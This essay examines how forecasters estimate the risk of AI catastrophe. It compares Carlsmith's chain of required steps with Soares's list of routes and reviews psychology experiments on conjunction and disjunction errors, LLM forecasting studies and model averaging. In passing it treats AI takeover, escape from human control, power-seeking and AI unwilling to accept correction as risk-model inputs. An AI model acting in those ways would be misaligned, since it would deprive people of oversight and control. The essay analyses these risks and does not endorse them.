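Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if catastrophe requires n steps, people who want to look reasonably uncertain about each step will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. If any one of n routes is enough for catastrophe, the same habit leads to (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, or 98.4% for six routes and 87.5% for three. Soares worried that Carlsmith's result came mostly from his choice of whether catastrophe or survival had to satisfy all the conditions.

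Carlsmith had also tried rewording his premises as claims about things going well. Soares thought this changed nothing, because the truth of any one of these claims would still be enough for survival. He wanted forecasters to write a separate list of what survival requires. Someone might say that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but he thought a forecaster should reconcile such a list with her list of steps to catastrophe.

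Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do need many things to happen. Multiplying probabilities is right, for example, for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought a good argument shows how many separate things it requires, and that anything connecting them should be a premise of its own. In Silver's case, that premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested the premise might be that progress is very fast, that civilisation is generally incompetent, or that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AGI arrives.

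He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, the total is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40 = 53.5%.

The commenter found the same weakness in Soares's longer list. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives the chance of survival only if failing to meet even one of them is always fatal.

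A forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report made a related complaint. This reviewer wanted people to ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, much as players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they are very likely to win. The reviewer argued that avoiding disaster with one AI system doesn't prevent someone else from building a worse one. Carlsmith's framing makes it easy to think about a single system and forget how many developers there will be. Carlsmith thought the full question was too broad for his report, because it would bring in misuse, disappointing futures and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity.

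But the reviewer still used Carlsmith's six premises, with probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. These multiply to 30%, about six times Carlsmith's original estimate. Soares got 69% from the same premises. So people can use this structure without reaching a low number, although it may affect which numbers feel reasonable to them.

### Counting too much

Forecasters who count routes can make the same mistakes as those who multiply steps, with the opposite effect on the risk. In the earlier example, a hidden fact gave each of three steps either a 90% or a 10% chance, with equal probability. Suppose the three items are routes to catastrophe instead. Someone who treats them as independent will put the risk at 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, but the correct answer is

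½ × (1 − 0.1³) + ½ × (1 − 0.9³) = 63.5%.

With the shared cause included, the chance of survival is 36.5% instead of 12.5%, the same figures as for completing all three steps in the earlier example. Forecasters who ignore a shared cause underestimate the probability of whichever outcome requires everything on the list. That outcome is catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument and survival in Soares's.

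Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also push an estimate up. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, produce a total risk of 9.6%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, because going lower feels uncomfortable, will arrive at 40%. People rarely write this calculation down. More often, they say that the case for AI risk is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

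In Harms's example of how badly this can go wrong, a 99% chance of survival in each of a hundred years produces a 63% risk of catastrophe (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A forecaster who divided the century into months and still felt that 99% was about right for each one would think catastrophe practically certain. Harms argues that 99% can't be a sensible default for a year like 2093, because the forecaster has to imagine a world that has already lived with superintelligence for decades.

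Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is dangerous, and otherwise it is harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a 10% chance of destroying humanity each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example. But the risk over the century is only 10%, because every year of survival makes it more likely that the AI is harmless. After fifty years, the annual risk has fallen below 0.01%.

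### One project or many

Carlsmith's steps and Soares's routes may partly describe different things. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that a single AGI project has to go through several steps to cause a catastrophe, while humanity has to survive every project. For the first project, the essay gives a 35% chance that the AI has goals that would lead it to seek power if misaligned, a 25% chance that alignment then fails, a 75% chance that the AI gets access to the outside world, and an 80% chance that it is strong enough to take over. These multiply to a 5.25% chance of catastrophe. Much more pessimistic estimates of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give 45%.

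The essay estimates the total risk from all projects at about 25%. Twenty independent projects with a 5.25% risk each would produce a total of 66%, but later projects are likely to be safer, according to the essay, as developers gain experience and use aligned AI. The projects' results are also correlated because developers share methods. If the first few projects go well, that is some evidence that the methods work, though they might still fail on more capable systems. The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls from one project to the next, which the essay doesn't model.

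### Layers of protection

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), lists four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that let people live, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these is enough, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%.

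The four conditions for survival are not fully independent. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) points out that people will probably use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching system is aligned. So if alignment fails, many forms of oversight fail too. Grossi therefore lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk to 9.4%. A second adjustment, for oversight that depends on a ban, raises it to 10.4%.

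*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme case of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they share every weakness.

The list may also be incomplete. Grossi adds a fifth story to cover all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it also has a 50% chance, the risk falls to 3.1%. Splitting that story into four, each with a 50% chance, lowers the risk to 0.4%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

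In a commentary on the same paper, Leonard Dung describes a scenario in which humanity survives because many misaligned AI systems keep each other in check, which the four stories don't cover well. He argues that forgetting a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, while forgetting a way to destroy humanity makes it too low. A list of survival stories therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, and a list of destruction stories gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

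This is a useful check, but both bounds depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who is too hopeful about oversight can get an "upper bound" below the true risk. The two lists also have to cover the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5.1% covers the period to 2070, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a few thousand years, so the similarity between his figure and their 6.25% means little.

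### Different ways for AI to go badly

Recent accounts of AI risk tend to combine separate routes to catastrophe with the steps within each route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. They reject multiplying one set of factors to cover all of these routes. Multiplying by an AI's autonomy, for example, would give zero risk for a system with no autonomy, even if people could use it to do enormous harm. A single route can still involve several steps, since the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and humanity has to be unable to recover. They give no overall probability because the routes overlap and influence each other.

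*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts a mixed structure into a formula. Transformative AI has to arrive (p₁) and take over (p₂), and then it has to be either misaligned (p₃) or aligned but unwilling to accept correction (p₄):

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 18.75%. Treating them as four steps would give 6.25%, and treating them as four independent routes would give 93.75%.

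*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes five families of bad outcomes. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI could escape human control, a few people could seize power, authoritarian countries could come to dominate democracies, or the world could end up in a "hot mess" with no single cause. The author, who is optimistic overall, thinks the hot mess is the most likely of the five if things go badly. In one version of it, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, and a secret arms race with China ends in a first strike.

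The hot mess is hard to fit into the formula for independent routes because it consists of several partial failures happening together, each of which might be survivable on its own. A forecaster who counts only full-scale disasters will miss it. But if she gives it a large probability and adds that to the other four, she may count the same events twice, because the families overlap. The families also include outcomes much milder than extinction.

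According to the essay, preventing one outcome can make another more likely. Restricting access to powerful AI may stop terrorists from using it but also concentrate power in fewer hands. Suppose two independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, so the total risk is 19%. A policy that cuts one to 5% but raises the other to 15% leaves the total at about 19%.

### Routes or steps

Anyone can describe the same catastrophe as a chain of required steps or as a list of separate routes. No evidence could therefore show that AI risk is disjunctive by nature, though it can show whether a particular item belongs in the chain or on the list. A step belongs in the chain if catastrophe can't happen without it, and a route belongs on the list if it would be enough to cause catastrophe even if everything else went well. A condition for survival is necessary only if humanity can't realistically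 survive without meeting it.

Which way of counting suits AI depends largely on whether people could recover after someone deploys a dangerous system. If a single failure is usually fatal, every developer is another route to catastrophe, and Soares's way is more natural. If people can usually contain a failure and learn from it, catastrophe requires several further steps, as in Carlsmith's chain. Smaller incidents provide some evidence about people's ability to recover, but they may not show how people would cope with a system far more capable than any they had contained.

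A forecaster can also use both structures together to see what else she must believe. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's original 5% risk and the 22.5% chance that all three of Soares's example conditions hold, and thinks that humanity is safe if they do. Then the entire 5% risk falls within the remaining 77.5%, which leaves a 72.5% chance that at least one condition is missing and humanity survives anyway. Dividing 72.5 by 77.5, she must believe that humanity has about a 94% chance of survival if at least one condition is missing. If that seems too high, she has to raise her estimate of the risk or of the chance that the conditions hold.

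## What experiments show about splitting a question into parts

Chains of steps and lists of routes both rely on people's judgment of either the parts or the whole. Psychologists have tested both kinds of judgment since the early 1970s, mostly with questions about marbles, medical facts and car trouble. Each side of the dispute over multiplying probabilities can find support in their results.

### Events that must all happen

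Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports an experiment in which people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. In the best-known version, a player can bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people prefer the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If the second bet is instead on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, most people prefer the single draw, although the seven draws win 52% of the time.

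People seem to start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little. So they overestimate outcomes that need every part to happen and underestimate outcomes that need only one. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events by itself, though it can't be. The errors look as if people average the two probabilities. Practice with the parts may not help much. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who had more experience of the separate events became better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they overestimated the combinations as much as before.

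Bar-Hillel's result poses a problem for Yudkowsky, who argues that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low. If a forecaster multiplies her probabilities for each stage and gets a much lower number than her instinctive estimate, the result suggests that the instinctive estimate may be too high. But Bar-Hillel's players knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent. A forecaster of AI risk has to estimate the probability of each stage herself, and Yudkowsky mostly criticises those estimates.

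### Details that make a story convincing

People can rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

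People sometimes judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of the events alone, and this mistake is more common when the events are linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. Another 90 students answered a version in which the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, and 29% made the same mistake.

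People don't always commit the conjunction fallacy. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites experiments in which as many as 85% of people committed it when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but as few as 10% when both were unlikely. Stories about AI often combine an unlikely event with a likely one. "AI takes control of the world" sounds unlikely to most people, and "companies race to deploy AI" sounds very likely, so adding the race may make the takeover seem more probable than it did alone.

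Tversky and Kahneman also warned that imagining scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A vivid account of an AI takeover could mislead people in this way, and so could a developer's careful plan for preventing one. People can spot the mistake if someone points it out. In a betting task with a coloured die, most students preferred to bet on a sequence of rolls that contained a shorter one they could have chosen, although the longer sequence could not be more likely. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 others the correct argument next to a tempting wrong one, 76% picked the correct one. Writing the steps down may similarly help a forecaster see that each added step can only lower the probability.

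### What a list leaves out

Engineers work out how a system can fail using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

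The people who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they counted only a small part of them there.

| Who saw the shortened tree | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
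| 16 mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students in the first row made only 16% of the necessary increase (6.2 points out of 39), and the mechanics made 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh given the difference between the groups, but the samples are small, and only 13 mechanics judged the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

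Part of the reason is that people don't think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and identified this one as a broad threat to likelihood estimates. People's uncertainty about which causes belonged in which category made the problem worse.

In a second experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. So a list of routes can affect people's estimate of the total as well as how they divide it up. This finding supports Yudkowsky's warning about missing routes, but it applies just as much to his own side. Readers of Carlsmith's chain will probably underrate the ways to reach catastrophe that bypass it, and readers of Soares's conditions will probably underrate the ways to survive without meeting them.

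Adding a category for everything else solves this only if people give it enough weight. Grossi gave his catch-all survival story far more weight than the students gave "other". Kaufman at first gave too much weight to his own catch-all categories.

### Longer lists, larger totals

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain results like these by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "Unpacking" a possibility means replacing a general description with a list of specific cases. This makes people rate the possibility as more likely, while unpacking the alternatives makes them rate it as less likely. Someone might give "an accident" a lower probability than "a car crash, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident", although both describe the same event.

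The researchers worried that people might take the longer list as a hint. To rule this out, they asked each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have exactly that many children. People had no reason to take a random digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians made a similar mistake when judging a hypothetical patient.

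Experts on world politics made the same mistake. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how these experts judge alternatives to history, including violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis. Imagining particular alternatives made many of them less sure that history had to turn out as it did, which can be a healthy correction. But the more effort they put into imagining alternatives, the more they tended to give too much probability to too many scenarios, and the total could exceed 100%. Someone who spends weeks imagining different AI disasters, or different ways people might stop them, runs the same risk.

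Another cause is the number of options on the list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, report that people seem to start by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little. As a simple model, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an AI disaster is 10%, but her answer is a weighted average, with nine-tenths of the weight on that belief and one-tenth on an equal split among the options.

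| Options on the form | Her answer for all disasters together |
|---|---|
| "Disaster" and "no disaster" | 14.0% |
| Five kinds of disaster and "no disaster" | 17.3% |
| "Disaster" and five kinds of good outcome | 10.7% |

In the second row, for instance, the disasters have five of the six equal shares, so her answer is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 83.3% = 17.3%. Giving a range instead of a single number wouldn't necessarily help. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper limits depended on the list in the same way.

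The effect would be worse for rare outcomes. If the same forecaster believed the chance was 0.1%, she would answer 5.1% on the form with two options, about fifty times what she believed. Practised forecasters probably rely much less on equal shares, but even a weight of one-hundredth would raise her answer to 0.6%.

Listing cases does not always inflate the total. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Totals below 100% can appear when people know very little. In one such experiment, some people estimated the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, others estimated the reverse, and the two averages added up to less than 100%. Hardly anyone has strong evidence for either claim, so both seem unlikely when judged alone. Forecasters could underestimate some of the more obscure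 routes to an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

These experiments show that different descriptions lead to different answers, but they rarely show which answer is right. In the car experiment, for instance, the shares treated as correct came from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Researchers have also compared estimates with the truth, mostly for quantities rather than probabilities. For example, someone might estimate how much coffee a country drinks in a year by multiplying its population, the share of people who drink coffee, the number of cups each drinker has in that time and the size of a cup.

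In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies, one of them Armstrong's own. Splitting a question into parts had improved accuracy on the nine problems where the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates less accurate.

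Splitting a question can help because errors in the parts may partly cancel. Suppose an estimate is made by multiplying four numbers, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4 (2 to the power of √4), while a direct guess at a huge quantity could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. But if all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. Splitting therefore works best when people know the parts much better than the whole and make unrelated mistakes about them.

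In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theodore Mullin tested whether splitting a question also improves people's estimates of their own uncertainty. They compared probability distributions that people gave directly for uncertain quantities with distributions built from estimates of the parts. Splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration. This test is closer to what forecasters of AI risk do, since they have to judge uncertainty and may not know the parts any better than the whole.

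Nuclear engineers, who routinely split questions into parts, have also had trouble with it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used judgment and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melting. Slovic and colleagues quote the study's official reviewers, who were "certain that the error bands are understated". Slovic and colleagues also describe a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Engineers had designed the systems to be independent, but the systems shared a weakness, as AI safeguards can in Dung and Mai's example.

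### Every task and every occupation

The way a question is described can shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. That forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later.

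Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines are better at every task, they could probably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

The group with the later date had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and a job they expected to be among the last to go. This may have worked like unpacking the alternative, since naming difficult jobs makes it easier to imagine one that machines can't do. Or the researchers may have interpreted "task" narrowly, as something like translating a page, and thought of an occupation as also including responsibility and dealing with other people. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

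Wording could change an estimate of AI risk at the first step, before the forecaster considers danger. If she began a chain with "machines can do every task by 2070" and took her probability from the survey, she would start above 50%, but she would start below 50% if she wrote "every occupation" instead.

These forecasts are from 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. In the year before the survey, the forecast for tasks had moved 13 years closer and the forecast for occupations 48 years closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of its panel covered only one threshold, artificial general intelligence, so it doesn't show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed.

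### Language models that split the work

Language models now make forecasts too, so researchers can test different ways of splitting the work on hundreds of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, it updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy tested it on 400 past questions about politics, markets and other subjects, and tried to filter out information from after the forecast date.

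Keeping this running summary helped two of the three models. Murphy scored them on a scale where always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect forecasts get 100. The summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which is not clearly different from zero. Murphy does not know why the models differed.

Murphy also tried a stricter kind of splitting. A model estimated how probable each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and Bayes' rule combined the estimates. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability in one go. The formula was correct, so the problem was probably in the estimates or in how pieces of evidence overlapped. More explicit arithmetic therefore doesn't always improve a forecast. This is only indirect evidence about chains like Carlsmith's, because Murphy's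 system splits up the evidence for an event, not the event itself.

The same model can also give different estimates when it answers a question more than once. On one question, five runs of Murphy's system all started at 50%, then diverged as their searches found different information, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On questions from prediction markets, the running summary reduced the typical standard deviation for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.4 points to 3.0.

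Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested models for inconsistency between related questions, for example by asking about an event and its opposite, or about two events separately and together. They measured how much a bettor could win by exploiting the contradictions. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. But a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong, for instance by giving every catastrophe a probability of zero.

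### How far the results support Yudkowsky

Of Yudkowsky's three charges, the fault trees support the one about missing routes. The charge about middling numbers depends on how likely the steps really are. Costello and Watts offer a model that makes this precise. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting, but misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

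(1 − 2d) × true probability + d,

which is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. In the simplest version of the model, d is the same for a single event and for a combination. (Costello and Watts extend it slightly to explain why the conjunction fallacy is sometimes so common.) With d at 5%, a forecaster would on average arrive at the following estimates.

| Outcome | True probability | Direct estimate | Estimate from the parts |
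|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 95%, all required | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| Six independent steps at 30%, all required | 0.07% | 5.1% | 0.11% |
| Ten independent routes at 1%, any one enough | 9.6% | 14% | 46% |

When every step is nearly certain, multiplying their probabilities gives much too low an answer, as Yudkowsky argues. When the steps are fairly unlikely, multiplying comes close, and the direct estimate is about 70 times too high. Adding up the probabilities of many small routes to disaster makes the risk look almost five times as large as it is.

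Most of Carlsmith's probabilities are in the middle of the range, where this kind of error is small. Reversing the formula for each of his six numbers, still with d at 5%, raises his result only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Doing the same for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps lowers their result from 0.40% to 0.38%, because the correction lowers numbers below 50%, such as their 40% and 16%. The correction is rough, since the formula describes averages and nobody knows the right d for these forecasters. But if either chain's result is far too low, a general pull towards 50% is probably not the main reason.

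None of these experiments directly tests the remaining criticism, that people condition too little on the earlier steps. Bar-Hillel's draws were independent, so there was nothing to condition on, and the forecasters in Istanbul judged the invasion and the suspension together without estimating one given the other. In a direct test, forecasters would give a chain of conditional probabilities on questions that resolve within a year or two. After some of the early steps had happened, they would estimate the later steps again, and researchers would compare these estimates with the original ones.

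## Trusting one detailed model or averaging over several

A forecaster who doubts her chain of steps can leave it as it is and ask how far to trust the result. She may have other ways of reaching a number, such as a list of routes or a comparison with past technologies. Model averaging combines the answers:

P = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the probability from model i, wᵢ is the weight she gives that model, and the weights add up to 1. If exactly one of the models is right, and each weight is the chance that it is the right one, this is the same rule that combined the risks under slow and rapid AI progress. In practice several models may be partly right, and then the weights express little more than how much she trusts each one.

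### What the weights do to extreme estimates

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% weight to a model that puts the risk at 90%. That model contributes 0.20 × 90% = 18%, and no other model can contribute less than zero, so her overall estimate must be at least 18%. A model with a very low estimate can't hold the average down in the same way. The table shows an example, which averages an estimate of 0.1% with one of 20%.

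| Weight on the 0.1% model | Weight on the 20% model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.30% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last row matches the median sceptic's final estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. A sceptic with that estimate could give a weight of at most 0.6% (0.12 divided by 20) to a model that puts the risk at 20%, even if everything else she believed implied no risk at all. That is a lot of confidence that the model is wrong, given that eight weeks of discussion didn't settle the argument. A similar limit applies to very worried people, since someone who puts the risk at 95% can give at most 5% weight to a model in which humanity is safe.

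A forecaster who averages over several models should shift weight toward those that better predicted what has happened. Suppose she gives 80% weight to a model that puts the risk at 0.1% and 20% weight to one that puts it at 20%, for an average of 4.1%. The first model implied a 10% chance of some rapid advance in AI, and the second implied a 40% chance. If the advance happens, the weights become equal, because 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20 × 0.40. Her average rises to about 10%, although neither model's estimate of the risk has changed.

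### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a forecaster with only one model has a reason to average, because the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

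P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

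The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory can be inadequate, the model can be a poor application of it, or someone can make a mistake in the calculation. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error.

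The paper concerns dangers such as particle accelerators, where the official risk estimates are tiny. It says the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds only if the argument is almost certainly sound, which few people would say of any argument about AI. Doubting the argument can move an estimate in either direction. If Carlsmith's chain has a 50% chance of being badly flawed, his 5.1% becomes 3.1% for someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 12.6% for someone who would otherwise put it at 20%.

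Accounting for possible flaws in her reasoning will nearly always raise a sceptic's estimate if it is very low. If her argument puts the risk at 0.1%, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, her estimate should be 0.59%. A second argument for the same conclusion would lower her estimate if its flaws were unrelated to the first one's. With a 10% chance of a flaw in each, both would fail only 1% of the time, and her estimate would drop to 0.15%.

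### Karnofsky's case for several perspectives

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends relying on several models at once. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes her best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, some quite crude, and gives more weight to the ones she considers robust. By "robust" Karnofsky means roughly that more information would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

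Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. His sequence thinker estimates the good each does per dollar, then discounts for uncertainty. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, once for possible errors and once for doubts about the charity's competence. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves 1/8,000 of the original. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, and a guess about the value of colonising space can easily be that large. The cluster thinker accepts that the calculation favours the space charity but gives that result little weight, however large the number, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing".

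He also worries that one wrong probability can make the result of a long chain badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics with ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had omitted a condition that is very unlikely to hold, his result would be far too high. Yudkowsky had the opposite worry, that Kaufman's cryonics estimate was too low. Carlsmith's 5% would likewise be too high if catastrophe required some improbable step that he left out.

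Averaging probabilities only partly limits the influence of an uncertain model. A forecaster who gives 1% weight to a model that puts the risk at 90%, and 99% weight to one that puts it at 0.1%, gets an average of 1.0%, ten times the estimate from the model she trusts most. If she averages the log-odds with the same weights, she gets 0.11%. This is closer to what Karnofsky wants, but the 1% weight can no longer be read as the probability that the high-risk model is right. If that probability really is 1%, the correct estimate is 1.0%.

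Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make good decisions rather than form accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without deciding how likely space colonisation is. He also says that giving an uncertain argument little weight is different from giving its conclusion a very low probability. So a sceptic can use his essay to justify ignoring a speculative argument when deciding what to do, but not to justify estimating the risk at 0.1%.

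Karnofsky still values sequence thinking for discussion and for finding surprising ideas, because it makes assumptions easy to see, and he thinks the world has too little of it. Cluster thinkers can be frustrating to argue with, since they may find no fault in an argument and still refuse to act on it. Karnofsky advises making the argument less uncertain, since pointing out that nobody has found a flaw will do little to persuade them.

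### What people mean by an outside view

Cluster thinkers often rely on outside views, which can draw on similar cases or on the track records of similar arguments or other forecasters. An inside view is an account of how the case at hand works, like Carlsmith's chain. The result of an outside view depends heavily on which comparison is chosen. The record of failed doomsday predictions suggests that the risk from AI is tiny, while the fate of other species after humans arrived suggests it is large.

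People use the term "outside view" for very different methods. It originally meant reference class forecasting, which is counting how often an event has happened in a set of similar cases. After reading the research on superforecasters, Kokotajlo urged forecasters to use the outside view more. He later heard people use the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to crowds, correcting for bias by instinct, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping the term. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears both on his list of things people call outside views and on his list of things they call inside views.

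His main complaint is that the good record of reference classes makes people trust methods that have no such record. Someone who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea strange. He also objects to forecasters who take a few methods of each kind and combine them using weights chosen by intuition. He says that Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, doesn't recommend this, and that the forecasting tournaments don't support it.

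One reader answered that the distinction between inside and outside views had often improved his own predictions, and that people misuse words like "truth" too. Another thought the methods on each list did have something in common, because the outside methods look for patterns and the inside methods look for causes. The first reader's milder advice was to ask what someone means by the term. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice. Asking seems enough to deal with his complaint, since a forecaster who has to name her comparison class can no longer rely on the label alone.

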